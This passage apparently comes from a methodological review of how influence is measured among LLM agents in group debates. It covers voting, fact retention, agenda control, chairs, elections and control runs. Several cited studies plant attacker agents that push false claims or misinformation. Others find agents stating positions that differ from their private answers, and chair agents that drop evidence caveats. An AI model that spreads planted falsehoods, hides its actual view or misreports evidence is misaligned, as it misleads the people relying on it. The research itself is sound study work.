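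On the MMLU-Pro questions, evenness of influence had a rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.55 with a correct final answer, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus and 0.35 to 0.39 for the judging model. When the initial majority was wrong, debates that scored high across the process measures recovered the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates that scored low. Part of this gap may be automatic, because a group that starts with a wrong majority usually needs some agents to change their answers, and two of the process measures count such changes. Accuracy levelled off or fell when several of the measures reached high values.

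An even spread of influence isn't always desirable. If one agent has the right answer, the others should follow it, as Pitre and colleagues acknowledge. They chose complementary roles so that each agent would have something distinct to contribute, which makes the correlations hard to apply to the usual debate among independent solvers.

Comparing scores across group sizes also requires care. In the political debates, evenness rose from 0.66 with three agents to 0.80 with five and 0.84 with seven. Larger groups may be harder to dominate, but an agent that changes position in a larger group also tends to move closer to more peers at once, which spreads the credit and would raise evenness on its own.

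### Proposals that win a vote

When agents draft rules instead of answering multiple-choice questions, they rarely produce the same one, so a vote can show whose proposal the group adopts. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents made laws for four dilemmas about AI, including a self-driving car collision and a symphony composed by AI. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, justified it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned its agent 10 points, and a tied or undecided vote earned 5.

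In the mixed groups, each of the ten agents ran a different open model. They played 120 rounds, of which 30 produced no winner. If all models had been equally successful, each would have won about nine of the remaining 90. DeepSeek-R1 won 21, Llama2 won 16 and Phi4-Reasoning won 13, while Gemma3 and Llama3 won one each. A spread this uneven is very unlikely to arise by chance, and the differences between models did not depend on the dilemma.

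Hota and Jokinen also ran groups of five agents that all used the same model. Gemma3's win rate rose from 0.01 in mixed groups to 0.19 in these, while Llama2's fell from 0.13 to 0.06. The same-model win rates measure how readily copies agree, not how well they persuade. One of the five copies wins every round that has a winner, so the average win rate can't exceed 0.20, however persuasive the model is. A rate of 0.19 means that the copies settled on a winner in about 95% of rounds, and 0.06 means about 30%. Llama2's copies voted for themselves 87% of the time, which would produce many ties. The researchers interpreted the results as weaker agents doing better when everyone reasons alike, but differences in how often the copies agreed are a simpler explanation.

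Group size also affects the reported advantage of moving first. The opening proposal prevailed in about 12% of mixed runs and 25% of same-model runs. If every agent had an equal chance, the figures would be 10% in the mixed groups of ten and 20% in the same-model groups of five, so group size accounts for most of the difference. It explains self-voting less easily. Random voting would produce self-voting rates of 10% and 20%, but the actual rates ranged from 3% to 44% across models in mixed groups and reached 74% for Qwen3 and 87% for Llama2 in same-model groups.

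A vote also doesn't necessarily show that an agent was convinced. Agents competing for points have a reason to vote for themselves or for a rival that seems unlikely to win. The study didn't check whether competing proposals differed, so some wins may have gone to one of several near-identical rules. But votes record endorsements that a search for names would miss. Depending on the model, agents in mixed groups named the author of the proposal they backed in only 11% to 54% of their votes.

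Other voting schemes make it harder for agents to favor their own proposals. In *Mixture-of-Models* (Pecerskis and Smirnovs, 2026), agents score one another's proposals without seeing which model wrote them, and the system discards any score an agent gives itself. Each agent has 100 points to distribute. The system averages the square roots of the scores, which favors broad support over concentrated support. A proposal that receives 64 and 36 points from two peers scores (8 + 6) / 2 = 7, while one that receives 100 and 0 scores (10 + 0) / 2 = 5. The winning proposal becomes the group's answer, even if the other agents would still choose their own drafts.

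### Facts that survive the discussion

A winning proposal may contain material from several agents. Researchers can track smaller contributions by giving each agent known facts and checking which ones appear later. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Deliberative Illusion* with 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 issues from news articles. GPT-5 broke each background text into short, checkable statements and marked those that could change someone's judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial stance of yes or no. Groups of agents then discussed the question for three rounds, and a judging model listed the facts in every message.

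Before the discussion, the agents' messages together contained almost all the critical facts. After three rounds, between about 22% and 72% of those facts no longer appeared in any agent's message, depending on the model, the subject and who could read whom. With GPT-4.1 on the news issues, 67.8% disappeared when every agent read all the others' messages, compared with 19.2% when the agents rewrote their views for three rounds without interacting, so most of the loss in that setting came from the exchange rather than from repeated rewriting. Some loss is harmless because a useful summary has to leave things out, but a single model rated the surviving facts as misleading about the original issue in 58% of the news cases and 65% of the moral ones.

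Wan and colleagues also score each agent separately by comparing the facts in its latest message with those it started with. They use the Jaccard index, the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either. On critical facts, the average fell by 61 to 85 percentage points. The index drops when an agent learns facts as well as when it forgets them, so this fall, though larger than the group-level loss, doesn't measure forgetting alone. An agent that started with four facts and now mentions all four, plus four from its peers, scores 4/8, the same as one that has forgotten two of its four and learned nothing (2/4).

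Neither score measures which agent's facts survived best, and the main results are averages over agents. Researchers could measure this with the same design by counting how many of the facts that only agent i started with later appear in other agents' messages or in the final text. One of the study's experiments comes close to this by giving one agent invented misinformation about a news story and the rest true facts. When all agents could read one another, 58.9% of the groups' final outputs contained the false material, and 37.4% of the other agents repeated it in their conclusions. Since only one agent had started with it, its spread is good evidence of that agent's influence. GPT-4.1 identified all of the falsehoods when it had the full article, so the agents running it were not simply unable to spot them.

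A count of surviving facts would favour general statements over fine detail. On a scale from 1 (fine detail) to 5 (highly compressed), surviving facts averaged 2.73 and facts that disappeared averaged 2.33. An agent that supplied general statements might therefore outrank one that supplied exact figures, even if the figures mattered more.

The facts agents retain and the positions they hold can also change independently. When Wan and colleagues told agents to be stubborn, the agents' stances stayed much more varied, but the number of facts they kept changed only slightly. An agent's evidence may therefore drop out of the discussion without anyone's stance changing, and a measure of position shifts alone would miss that loss.

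### Direction, size and timing

Adoption links a change of position to a particular peer, while position shifts describe the change itself and so are useful even when its source is unclear. On questions with known answers, a shift can be corrective, harmful or neither. Hao and colleagues isolated 960 adoptions by agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone. In 316 of these, almost a third, the agent moved from one wrong answer to another. Counting only gains and losses in accuracy would miss these adoptions, although they show influence as clearly as any other.

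On questions without a correct answer, a change in position can be classified as towards or away from the group. Pitre and colleagues call an agent responsive when it moves closer to the average stance its peers held in the previous round. This doesn't establish that the peers caused the move. An agent with an assigned stance may drift back to its underlying model's usual view, and if a peer already holds that view, the change can be mistaken for that peer's influence. Wan and colleagues found that in 59% to 76% of cases, across models and communication structures, a group's final majority matched the answer its underlying model gave when asked directly.

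Measuring the size of a change distinguishes a full reversal from a slight softening. Pitre and colleagues' engagement score averages the distance each agent moves per round, again weighted by how well it justifies the new stance. For multiple-choice answers, a switch counts as 1 and no switch as 0, so a switch between two nearly equivalent options counts as the same distance as one between opposites. The invented discussion has three switches in eight opportunities (four agents over two rounds), so with weights of 1 its engagement score is 0.375.

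To detect a sudden collapse of disagreement, the same researchers measure how much of the total convergence happens in the single round with the largest drop in diversity. In the example, the entropy of the answers is 2 bits in round 1, 1.5 in round 2 and 0 in round 3, so the last round accounts for 1.5 of the 2 bits, or 75%. Their balance score subtracts this proportion from 1, with a further penalty if the group alternates between converging and diverging. The example group never diverges, so it scores 0.25. Timing alone doesn't show whether a group converged late because an argument finally succeeded or because agents gave in together.

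Early rounds deserve the closest attention, at least when an agent is pushing a false claim. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds while up to three of them kept asserting the same wrong answer. With three such attackers, five of the six models tested reached half of their eventual rate of wrong answers within one round. About 80% of the eventual errors were present by round 4. Comparing only the first and last rounds would give the same number of changed answers but would not show how quickly they changed.

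### What stated positions leave out

Counting changes of position misses influence on an agent that already agrees with its peers. A peer's argument might make that agent more confident or stop it from changing its mind, but neither effect would appear in the count. In many datasets, agents agree from the start on a large share of the questions. Hao and colleagues' five agents gave the same initial answer to 3,852 of 4,900 questions (79%), and the study tracked changes of position only on questions where they disagreed.

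Some of that agreement is on a wrong answer. If all agents start with the same wrong answer and keep it, no positions shift, just as when all agents start with the right answer and keep it. Shared errors also limit correction on disputed questions. In Hao and colleagues' study, 49% of the agents that started wrong and stayed wrong when reconsidering alone had no peer with the correct answer. Those agents' failure to improve is weak evidence of how open they were to persuasion.

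An agent's stated position can also differ from its private answer. Huang and colleagues tested this by asking each ordinary agent the question after every round, in a separate call that its peers couldn't see. With three attackers, agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Agents with a false private answer more often hedged or avoided the claim in the discussion than endorsed it. An influence score based on public endorsements would therefore have greatly understated the attackers' influence.

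Changes of mind after speaking explain only part of this gap, because 87.7% of the turns followed by a false private answer were also preceded by one. The agents were also doing more than summarising the discussion, since they kept the false answer in 86.4% of cases when the researchers asked for their own view. The public labels are less reliable, because a judging model can easily miss an implicit endorsement in free conversation.

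In the private answers, an agent that had not yet adopted the false answer switched to it in 9% of rounds when no other ordinary agent had adopted it, and in 66% when five or more had. The agents that had already switched may have helped spread the false answer, or agents may have been easier to mislead on some questions. If the agents that switched did help, the attackers deserve credit for starting the spread, but a count of direct persuasion would credit part of it to the agents they had persuaded.

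Conversely, an agent sometimes states the group's answer while part of its original reasoning remains. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used questions with an unstated middle step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After the agent answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the capital of a different country. As the agent began its second answer, the researchers used its internal activity to rank the words it was inclined to produce, and checked whether the original country, which nobody had mentioned, was among the top 100.

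Among agents that gave in, the original country appeared more often than an unrelated one by 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 24 for Gemma-4-E4B, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B and only 3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on just 8% of questions, so its figure rests on roughly 50 cases. When Ni and Zou hid the agent's earlier answer, the gap was between 25 and 43 points in all four models, which suggests that the agents were not just reading the country back from that answer. A stated switch may therefore reflect less persuasion than it appears to, though this doesn't prove that the agents secretly believed their first answer, because a model can work out a step in the question without endorsing the conclusion.

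Researchers can reduce both problems by recording private answers alongside public ones. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) asks each agent for its honest view before the discussion, in a separate context with no group history, as a baseline for later shifts. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) adds a question about what the agent thinks its peers privately believe. An agent may move towards a consensus it has only inferred from ambiguous comments, so the benchmark also measures whether agents return to their earlier judgement once they learn what the others privately decided.

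## Agenda-setting and the chair

Adoption counts begin once an option is under discussion. Agents can also affect the result through agenda-setting, which means deciding which questions and options the group discusses, and in what order. A chair, if the group has one, often holds much of this power.

### How the order of votes can decide a result

Suppose three agents rank the options U, V and W as follows:

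| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | V | W |
| 2 | V | W | U |
| 3 | W | U | V |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer U to V, agents 1 and 2 prefer V to W, and agents 2 and 3 prefer W to U. Every option therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one. The chair picks two options for a first vote, and the winner then faces the remaining option.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
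|---|---|---|---|
| V against W | V | V against U | U |
| U against W | W | W against V | V |
| U against V | U | U against W | W |

The option that the chair holds back always wins. The chair can therefore get any of the three results without casting a vote or changing anyone's mind.

This assumes that agents vote for the option they prefer in each pair, but an agent that looks ahead may not. If the chair holds back U, agent 2 can see that V would win the first round only to lose to U, agent 2's last choice. It does better to vote for W, which would beat U. A chair that expects this can change which option it holds back. When all three agents look ahead, holding back V produces U, holding back W produces V, and holding back U produces W, so the order still decides the result.

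When options vary along several dimensions, such as spending on several services, majority preferences usually contain cycles. Richard McKelvey's 1976 paper, *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control*, showed that, under certain assumptions, a chair can use these cycles to find a series of pairwise votes that leads from any starting option to any other, even one that every member likes less. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Charles Plott and Michael Levine studied real choices by a flying club and laboratory committees, and found that the agenda influenced what people chose.

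Cycles are uncommon when there are few options. If three agents each ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 5.6%, would produce a cycle. In every other case, one option beats both others and wins regardless of the order of votes, provided that the agents don't vote strategically. Copies of one model probably produce similar rankings, which would make cycles rarer still. Agents that draft a policy with many adjustable parts are closer to McKelvey's case. Debates among agents commonly end in a single vote over all the options, where the agenda matters mainly because it determines which options are on the ballot.

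### Measures of agenda-setting

One measure credits each option that reaches the vote to the agent that first raised it. An agent that first raised two of five such options has a share of 0.4. The measure suits open questions, where the agents supply the options. In the invented discussion among A, B, C and D, each agent is the first to give one of the four answers and so has a share of 0.25, but whoever wrote the question set the agenda by including all four answers in it.

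Speaking order distorts this measure, because the first speaker gets credit for options that any agent would have mentioned. Rotating the order over repeated runs helps. Researchers can also ask every agent for a private list of options beforehand and give credit only for options that no other agent listed.

A second measure tracks framing, the consideration that a message treats as most important. Suppose a group is discussing a city's bus service, and B is the first to treat it as a question of cost. A person or a judging model can label the main consideration in each later message and calculate what share of the other agents' messages keep B's framing. This measure also needs a baseline, because if 70% of agents answering alone already focus on cost, the same share in later messages is no evidence that B influenced them.

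Options that no agent mentions don't appear in the transcript, so researchers need an outside list to find them. They can build one from independent answers to the same question. If those answers contain eight distinct options and the discussion mentions five of them, its coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. The missing three may have been poor options. The transcript can't show which agent, if any, kept them out, but repeating the discussion with a different opening speaker or chair could.

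The closest evidence on agents concerns how many proposals they make. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 18 agents that produced three kinds of goods over 30 rounds. In each round, agents met in small communities and proposed how others should divide their labour, but no agent had to comply. The researchers measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals. In a regression, the coefficient on proposal intensity was 0.820 when all groups had the same skills and 0.780 when their skills were complementary. The coefficients on communication intensity were 0.046 and −0.005, neither reliably different from zero.

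Ji and colleagues attribute authority to "agenda control" rather than to effort spent communicating. They may be right, but their measure of authority is based on an agent's proposals, so part of the link between proposals and authority may be automatic. They also used a language model to score communication intensity, while they computed the other figures directly from the logs. Errors in the model's scores could hide a real effect of communication on authority. Making many proposals is also different from controlling which proposals the group considers.

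### Three powers of a chair

A chair that runs the discussion can decide who speaks, which question comes next and when to stop. These choices can affect the outcome even if the chair never states an opinion. For example, when Xu, Hooi and Qiao changed only the speaking order, they changed how often the stronger model's answer prevailed.

A chair may also break ties. Suppose four agents choose between two options by majority vote, and the chair has an ordinary vote and a casting vote. If the other three split two to one, the chair can side with the two and give them a majority, or side with the one and break the tie in its favour. The chair therefore decides the result unless the other three all agree. If they vote independently and at random, the chair is decisive with probability 0.75. An ordinary member is decisive only when the other two ordinary members both oppose the chair, which has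 probability 0.25. Agents don't vote at random, but deadlocks did occur in Hota and Jokinen's law-making game.

The third power is writing the synthesis, which lets the chair choose which facts and objections appear in the final text. Some protocols also let the chair reject the majority's answer. The other agents can correct the text only if they see it before it becomes final.

Studies of agents give the chair different combinations of these powers, so the effect of "having a chair" in one study may have little to do with the effect in another. To separate the powers' effects, a researcher has to grant them one at a time.

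Chair occupancy is the share of sessions or rounds in which an agent holds the chair. In the invented discussion, C chairs all three rounds, so its occupancy is 1 and everyone else's is 0. Occupancy doesn't show whether holding the chair affected the outcome. C might have prevailed just as often as an ordinary member, or the others might have reached P with any of them in the chair.

Holding the chair is a measure of influence only if results change with who holds it. To test this, researchers can keep the agents and questions fixed and rotate the chair. Suppose the group ends on agent C's initial answer in 60% of the discussions that C chairs and in 45% of those that others chair. Chairing then raises C's rate by 15 percentage points. If both figures were 60%, C might still be influential, but not because it holds the chair.

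Guo, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams*. Their agents did housework in a simulated home, finding objects in different rooms and bringing them together. Teams that combined GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo finished sooner and exchanged less text when GPT-4 led than when GPT-3.5-turbo did. The choice of leader therefore affected the team's efficiency, though the study did not measure whose opinions prevailed.

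### How agents choose a leader

Guo and colleagues also let agents elect a leader, with a new election about every nine steps. The agents often voted for someone else to lead. One agent supported a teammate because that teammate had found an object the team needed, but in most cases the researchers couldn't tell whether a vote was reasoned or arbitrary. GPT-3.5-turbo agents ignored the request to hold elections.

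Teams of three GPT-4 agents finished faster with elections than with a fixed leader, but they communicated much more. The evidence for the speedup is modest, because the reported p-value of below 0.05 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same figures would give about 0.07. The evidence that having a leader helps at all is also modest. Appointing one reduced completion time by 9.76% for three GPT-3.5-turbo agents (one-sided p below 0.05) and by 5.28% for three GPT-4 agents (p = 0.20).

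Another early experiment gave the elected agent explicit control over the discussion. In *Helmsman of the Masses?*, Du and Zhang (2024) added a Sheriff to Werewolf, a game much like Mafia, with two secret Werewolves among seven players. Players elect the Sheriff on the first day. The Sheriff chooses whether the player on its left or right speaks first. It also sums up the discussion and recommends how to vote.

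Du and Zhang measured how reliable the other players considered the Sheriff and how much the Sheriff affected their votes. For the first measure, each player guesses the others' roles and rates its confidence from 5 to 10. The program converts these guesses into reliability scores, which for a villager run from 1 for a player it firmly believes to be a Werewolf to 10 for one it firmly trusts. Du and Zhang concluded that few of the models they tested were capable of opinion leadership. Even those models' influence may not come from the Sheriff's office. Players elect the Sheriff, so the winner may be a player that others already trusted and that would have swayed votes without the office.

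*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) studied elections in groups that share a renewable resource. In the paper's AgentElect framework, agents privately decide how much to harvest. The remaining stock then grows by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a maximum, and the simulation ends early if the stock falls below a minimum. Most groups had eight agents, and simulations lasted at most six cycles.

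In groups with elections, four agents ran as candidates, with instructions that gave them different attitudes to the common good. These ranged from altruistic (putting the group's harvest first, even when that left them worse off) through prosocial and individualistic to competitive (maximising their own harvest and minimising everyone else's). In every cycle, each candidate proposed a policy and the remaining agents voted. The winner's policy then guided the harvest, and the winner opened the discussion and reported on the harvest using figures that only it could see. Ties were settled at random, so the leader had no casting vote.

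Averaged over the models and settings, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer. Compared with groups under fixed leaders, they harvested 16.7% more and survived 35.5% longer. The GPT-4o results, from groups of eight whose instructions encouraged honesty, show how much the second comparison depends on which fixed leaders are included:

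| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118.09 | 1.90 |
| Elected, average | 178.55 | 4.47 |
| Fixed, average | 167.20 | 3.83 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 220.62 | 5.80 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 181.90 | 5.20 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165.10 | 3.20 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101.20 | 1.10 |

A fixed prosocial leader did better than elections. Excluding only the competitive leader would raise the fixed-leader average to about 189, which is also above the elected average. In this setting, elections seem to have helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out. But in groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents, elections with one mix of candidates produced a harvest of 207.13, compared with 172.90 under a fixed prosocial leader.

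The elected groups also differed in membership. In a group of eight, half the agents were candidates with assigned attitudes, and some of these candidates harvested sparingly whether or not they won. Their restraint could have preserved the resource even without an election. But the fixed-leader results show that who leads matters, since changing the leader from competitive to prosocial more than doubled the harvest.

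Voters favoured prosocial and altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes. To see whether the losers still had influence, Faulkner and colleagues built a network from the discussions, adding a link each time an agent named another or nominated it to speak next. In groups with one candidate of each type, prosocial candidates scored 82.60 on incoming links and competitive ones 63.40. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that losing candidates were cited as often as elected leaders. That conclusion is too strong, because prosocial candidates scored 30% higher and a small experiment can miss a real difference.

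In groups with more self-interested candidates, individualistic candidates lost elections but scored higher than prosocial ones on a measure similar to random-walk centrality. Faulkner and colleagues call these losing candidates "influential outsiders". But the score depends on how agents mention each other, and many of the mentions may have been complaints, because agents had good reason to name peers that harvested too much. Showing that the losers had influence would require evidence that they changed how others harvested.

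Votes can also follow cues that have nothing to do with a candidate's policy or ability. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents to agree on a leader. The agents came from three to five families of open-weight models. In each round, every agent cast a vote and sent a message to two peers. The group succeeded if one candidate received at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. No agent gained anything from a leader of its own family.

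The researchers varied whether agents could see each agent's model family. They linked agents according to how often one agent's next vote matched the vote a peer had just sent it, looked for clusters in this network and compared them with the families. A score of about 0 means the clusters match the families no better than chance, and 1 means a perfect match. The score was 0.02 to 0.08 without labels and 0.24 to 0.53 with them. When agents saw shuffled, false labels, the clusters matched those labels (0.18 to 0.35) better than the real families (0.04 to 0.18). Arbitrary colour labels also split the groups.

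A matching vote could be a coincidence, so Del Giudice and colleagues also calculated, just before each agent responded, how likely its model was to repeat a peer's vote. When labels were visible, agents favored votes from peers that shared their label. When the labels were false, agents still favored peers with the same label rather than peers with the same underlying model.

Visible labels also made elections slower. Groups needed 38% to 46% more rounds, generated 76% to 86% more tokens and succeeded 4% to 15% less often, depending on group size. In a variant using GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, each group submitted its elected leader's answer, and labelled groups were right 9% less often with nine agents and 11% less often with twelve. All the models were fairly small, so larger ones may react differently to labels.

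### What chairs do with the material they receive

Choosing a chair matters more if the chair's contribution can change the group's direction. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, looked for such effects in committees of five agents that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds. The agents could have roles: a Chair responsible for synthesis and four members representing welfare, rights, equity and security. The researchers ran each committee about 20 times with identical instructions and the models' randomness setting at zero.

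In each round, the agents' preferences over three policy options were averaged, and the distance between the averages from repeated runs was measured. A growth rate, λ, was then fitted to this distance from round 3 to round 20. In a health scenario with GPT-4.1-mini, λ was 0.0221 without roles and 0.0541 with them. At these rates, the distance would grow over those 17 rounds by a factor of about 1.5 without roles and 2.5 with them.

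When Shimao and colleagues removed one role at a time, removing the Chair reduced λ most. Removing any other role made almost no difference or increased it. The estimated effect of the Chair pointed the same way in all five scenarios they tested, most clearly in one on health and one on immigration. A likely explanation is that small differences in a synthesis spread because every agent reads it and builds on it. This shows that the role affects how reproducible the result is, but not that the Chair pulls the group towards its own view or makes its decisions worse. (Removal tests in general raise further problems of interpretation.)

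A chair that only writes the synthesis can work with better material than any member had alone. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) gave 100 written eye-disease cases to three councils of four models each. Each model first diagnosed the case and proposed a treatment plan alone. All four then ranked the anonymised answers, including their own. The chair, the member with the highest public ranking, then read the answers and reviews and wrote the council's response.

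| Council | Correct: members' average | Correct: council | Potentially harmful: members' average | Potentially harmful: council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 90.8% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Fast models | 86.5% | 96.0% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open-source models | 83.2% | 91.0% | 38.5% | 22.0% |

A separate model graded the answers against an expert-written reference. The councils clearly improved on their average member, but these figures do not isolate the chair's influence. The chair was probably already better than average, and it saw each case again before writing. A fair test would compare the council's answers with answers the chair revised alone, and then with those a different chair wrote from the same drafts and reviews.

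*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating what a chair does. It tested eight models as "senior agents", which turn other agents' reports into a decision, in 12,392 simulated episodes. Because the reports were written in advance, the researchers could change only one part and see whether the decision changed.

In one scenario, an agent acting as area chair at a machine-learning conference read a paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, then recommended acceptance or rejection. A second agent, the program chair, read the same documents and the recommendation, then made the decision. Three of the reviews were vague and argued against the conference's actual decision, while the fourth was detailed and argued for it. The program chair sided with the three vague reviews in 48% of cases. The rate ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

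Some of these decisions may reflect the models' own view of the paper. When they saw only the paper, they disagreed with the conference in 31% of cases, so the reviews added about 17 percentage points. Removing the numerical scores made little difference. In a smaller test with four models and 30 papers, 28% of decisions followed the vague reviews when they outnumbered the detailed one two to one, 53% at three to one, and 62% at four to one. With two reviews on each side, the models leaned towards the detailed ones, so they could tell the two kinds apart but often followed the majority anyway.

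Telling the agents to judge independently and not just count votes reduced majority-following from 48% to 28%. It also reduced majority-following from 99% to 91% when the majority had the better reviews, which were detailed and agreed with the conference.

Without that instruction, the program chair matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Xie and colleagues infer that the area chair's judgement passed through almost unchanged. But the same model played both roles and read the same documents, so the program chair might have reached the same decision without the recommendation. Withholding the recommendation in a matched run would show how much influence the area chair had.

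Senior agents resisted a different kind of pressure much better. In simulated US Supreme Court cases, one side's lawyer misstated a procedural fact, such as the lower court's decision, but the case record was correct. The agents repeated the error as fact in only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). They may have checked the record or remembered the real cases from training.

The third scenario shows how a synthesis can change what reaches the reader. Agents wrote reports for UK parliamentary inquiries from written evidence, which included one key claim from each of two opposing witnesses. Each claim came with two limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted scope. Without special instructions, 415 of the 960 reports (43%) cited only one of the two claims. When agents cited a claim, they dropped both limitations 47% of the time. A reminder to synthesise evidence from all witnesses reduced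 this to 33%.

The rate of lost limitations is uncertain. Three human annotators checked a sample, and their estimates ranged from 14% to 85%, although their majority verdict agreed with the automatic figure. The witnesses were also fixed documents that could not respond. In a live deliberation, an agent that saw the chair's draft could object to a missing caveat before the text became final.

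## Control runs and removal tests

Researchers can't tell from a transcript whether a peer's message caused an agent to change its answer, because agents often change their answers unprompted. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions three times, with no peers involved, two answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time. If researchers simply count adopted answers, they credit the peer even when the two agents reached the same answer separately. To distinguish persuasion from coincidence, they need further runs in which they withhold the peers' messages, remove an agent or change a message's content.

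### The reflection control

In a reflection control, agents reconsider without seeing their peers' messages, which gives a baseline rate for changes of position. Suppose 40 of 100 agents move to position P after reading a peer that argues for it, and 30 of 100 do so in the control. Reading the peer then accounts for a net increase of ten moves, but the comparison can't identify which agents the peer moved.

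Hao and colleagues started the three runs described earlier (reflection, peers' answers only, and answers with reasoning) from the same first answers by GPT-4o agents. They could therefore sort 5,200 cases, each consisting of one agent and one disputed question, by how the agent responded:

| Agent's response | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
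| Kept it alone, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing only answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Kept it in both of those runs, but adopted a peer's answer after seeing reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Other patterns | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

The figure of 960 probably overstates the effect of peers' answers, because an agent that kept its answer once in the control might have changed it on another try. In another 581 cases, the agent changed its answer when alone but kept it after seeing its peers' answers. Some of these agents may have kept their answers because a peer agreed with them, and others by chance. If chance were the only cause, agents would change only with peers about as often as they changed only without them. But they changed only with peers in 1,094 cases, a net difference of 513 cases, or 9.9% of the total.

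The 960 adoptions included 349 corrective shifts and 295 harmful ones. The 487 that occurred only after agents saw reasoning included 146 corrective and 166 harmful shifts, a difference that could be due to chance. How often peers help depends heavily on how many of them are right. When Hao and colleagues constructed the answers of four peers, agents' accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

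On the disputed questions, individual agents were more accurate after reading peers' reasoning (45.9%) than after reflection (42.2%), but the group did not improve. A majority vote over all 4,900 questions was 77.35% accurate in both conditions. The majority was right only after reading peers' reasoning on 107 questions, and only after reflection on another 107. Reading peers' reasoning also used 57% more tokens than reflection.

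The wording of the control prompt affects how often agents change their answers. Of agents shown their earlier answer, 8.8% changed it when told simply to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A control that encourages more doubt than the debate prompt will therefore make peers look less influential than they are. The rate also varies by model. On the main benchmark, reflection changed 11.9% of answers for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus, so researchers can't use one model's control rate for another.

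Batra and colleagues ran the control on a wider range of questions. Their benchmark has 2,400 questions, divided equally among knowledge and reasoning, values and moral judgement, and safety, which includes deciding whether to refuse a request. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. For the other 700, the researchers can tell whether peers moved an agent, but not whether its answer improved. They ran three-round debates with Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.

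Debate improved on a vote over the initial answers by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen (from 88.0% to 89.2%), 1.2 points for Gemma and 0.5 points for Llama. The gain for Llama was within the margin of error. These figures exclude questions on which any agent gave an unreadable answer. With those questions included, the gain would have been about three points, but only because unreadable answers counted as wrong and were most common in the first round.

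The increase in unanimous wrong answers was clearer. Their share was 6.6% after reflection and 9.8% after debate for Qwen, and 11.8% and 19.2% for Llama. For Gemma, the increase was 3.6 points. When the initial majority was wrong, the whole group ended on that wrong answer 76% of the time after debate for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama after reflection.

The control also helps show when an agent settles on a new answer. In the test described earlier, agents had to answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. The share of answer changes that had already happened by then was 43 percentage points higher in debate than in reflection for Qwen, 36 points higher for Gemma and 17 points higher for Llama.

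With Qwen, the researchers also inserted other text before the forced answer. Neutral filler left a gap of 47 points between debate and reflection, so the delay made little difference. Reasoning about an unrelated question reduced the gap to 4.6 points. Batra and colleagues conclude that text that merely looks like reasoning does not preserve the difference. But the gap narrowed mainly because the reflection figure rose from 22.3% to 48.0%, while the debate figure fell only from 65.4% to 52.6%. This test is hard to interpret because the irrelevant text may have made agents more likely to abandon their old answers even without peers.

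### Removing one agent

A reflection control removes all peers at once, so it can't distinguish one peer's influence from another's. A removal test, also called leave-one-out, reruns the whole discussion without one agent and compares the results.

Suppose a researcher reruns the invented discussion 100 times with all four agents and 100 times without each of them, and counts how often the group ends on P:

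| Condition | Runs ending on P | Effect of the agent's presence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agents | 70 | | |
| Without A | 60 | +10 points | −3 to +23 |
| Without B | 70 | 0 | −13 to +13 |
| Without C | 10 | +60 points | +49 to +71 |
| Without D | 90 | −20 points | −31 to −9 |

If the proportions ending on P are p₁ and p₂ and each condition has n runs, the standard error of their difference is

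√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

For A, this is √(0.0021 + 0.0024), or about 6.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 13 points on either side of the estimate. A's apparent effect of ten points could therefore be chance. If the true effect is ten points, the researcher would need about 350 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. B's result is equally uncertain and is compatible with an effect of up to 13 points in either direction.

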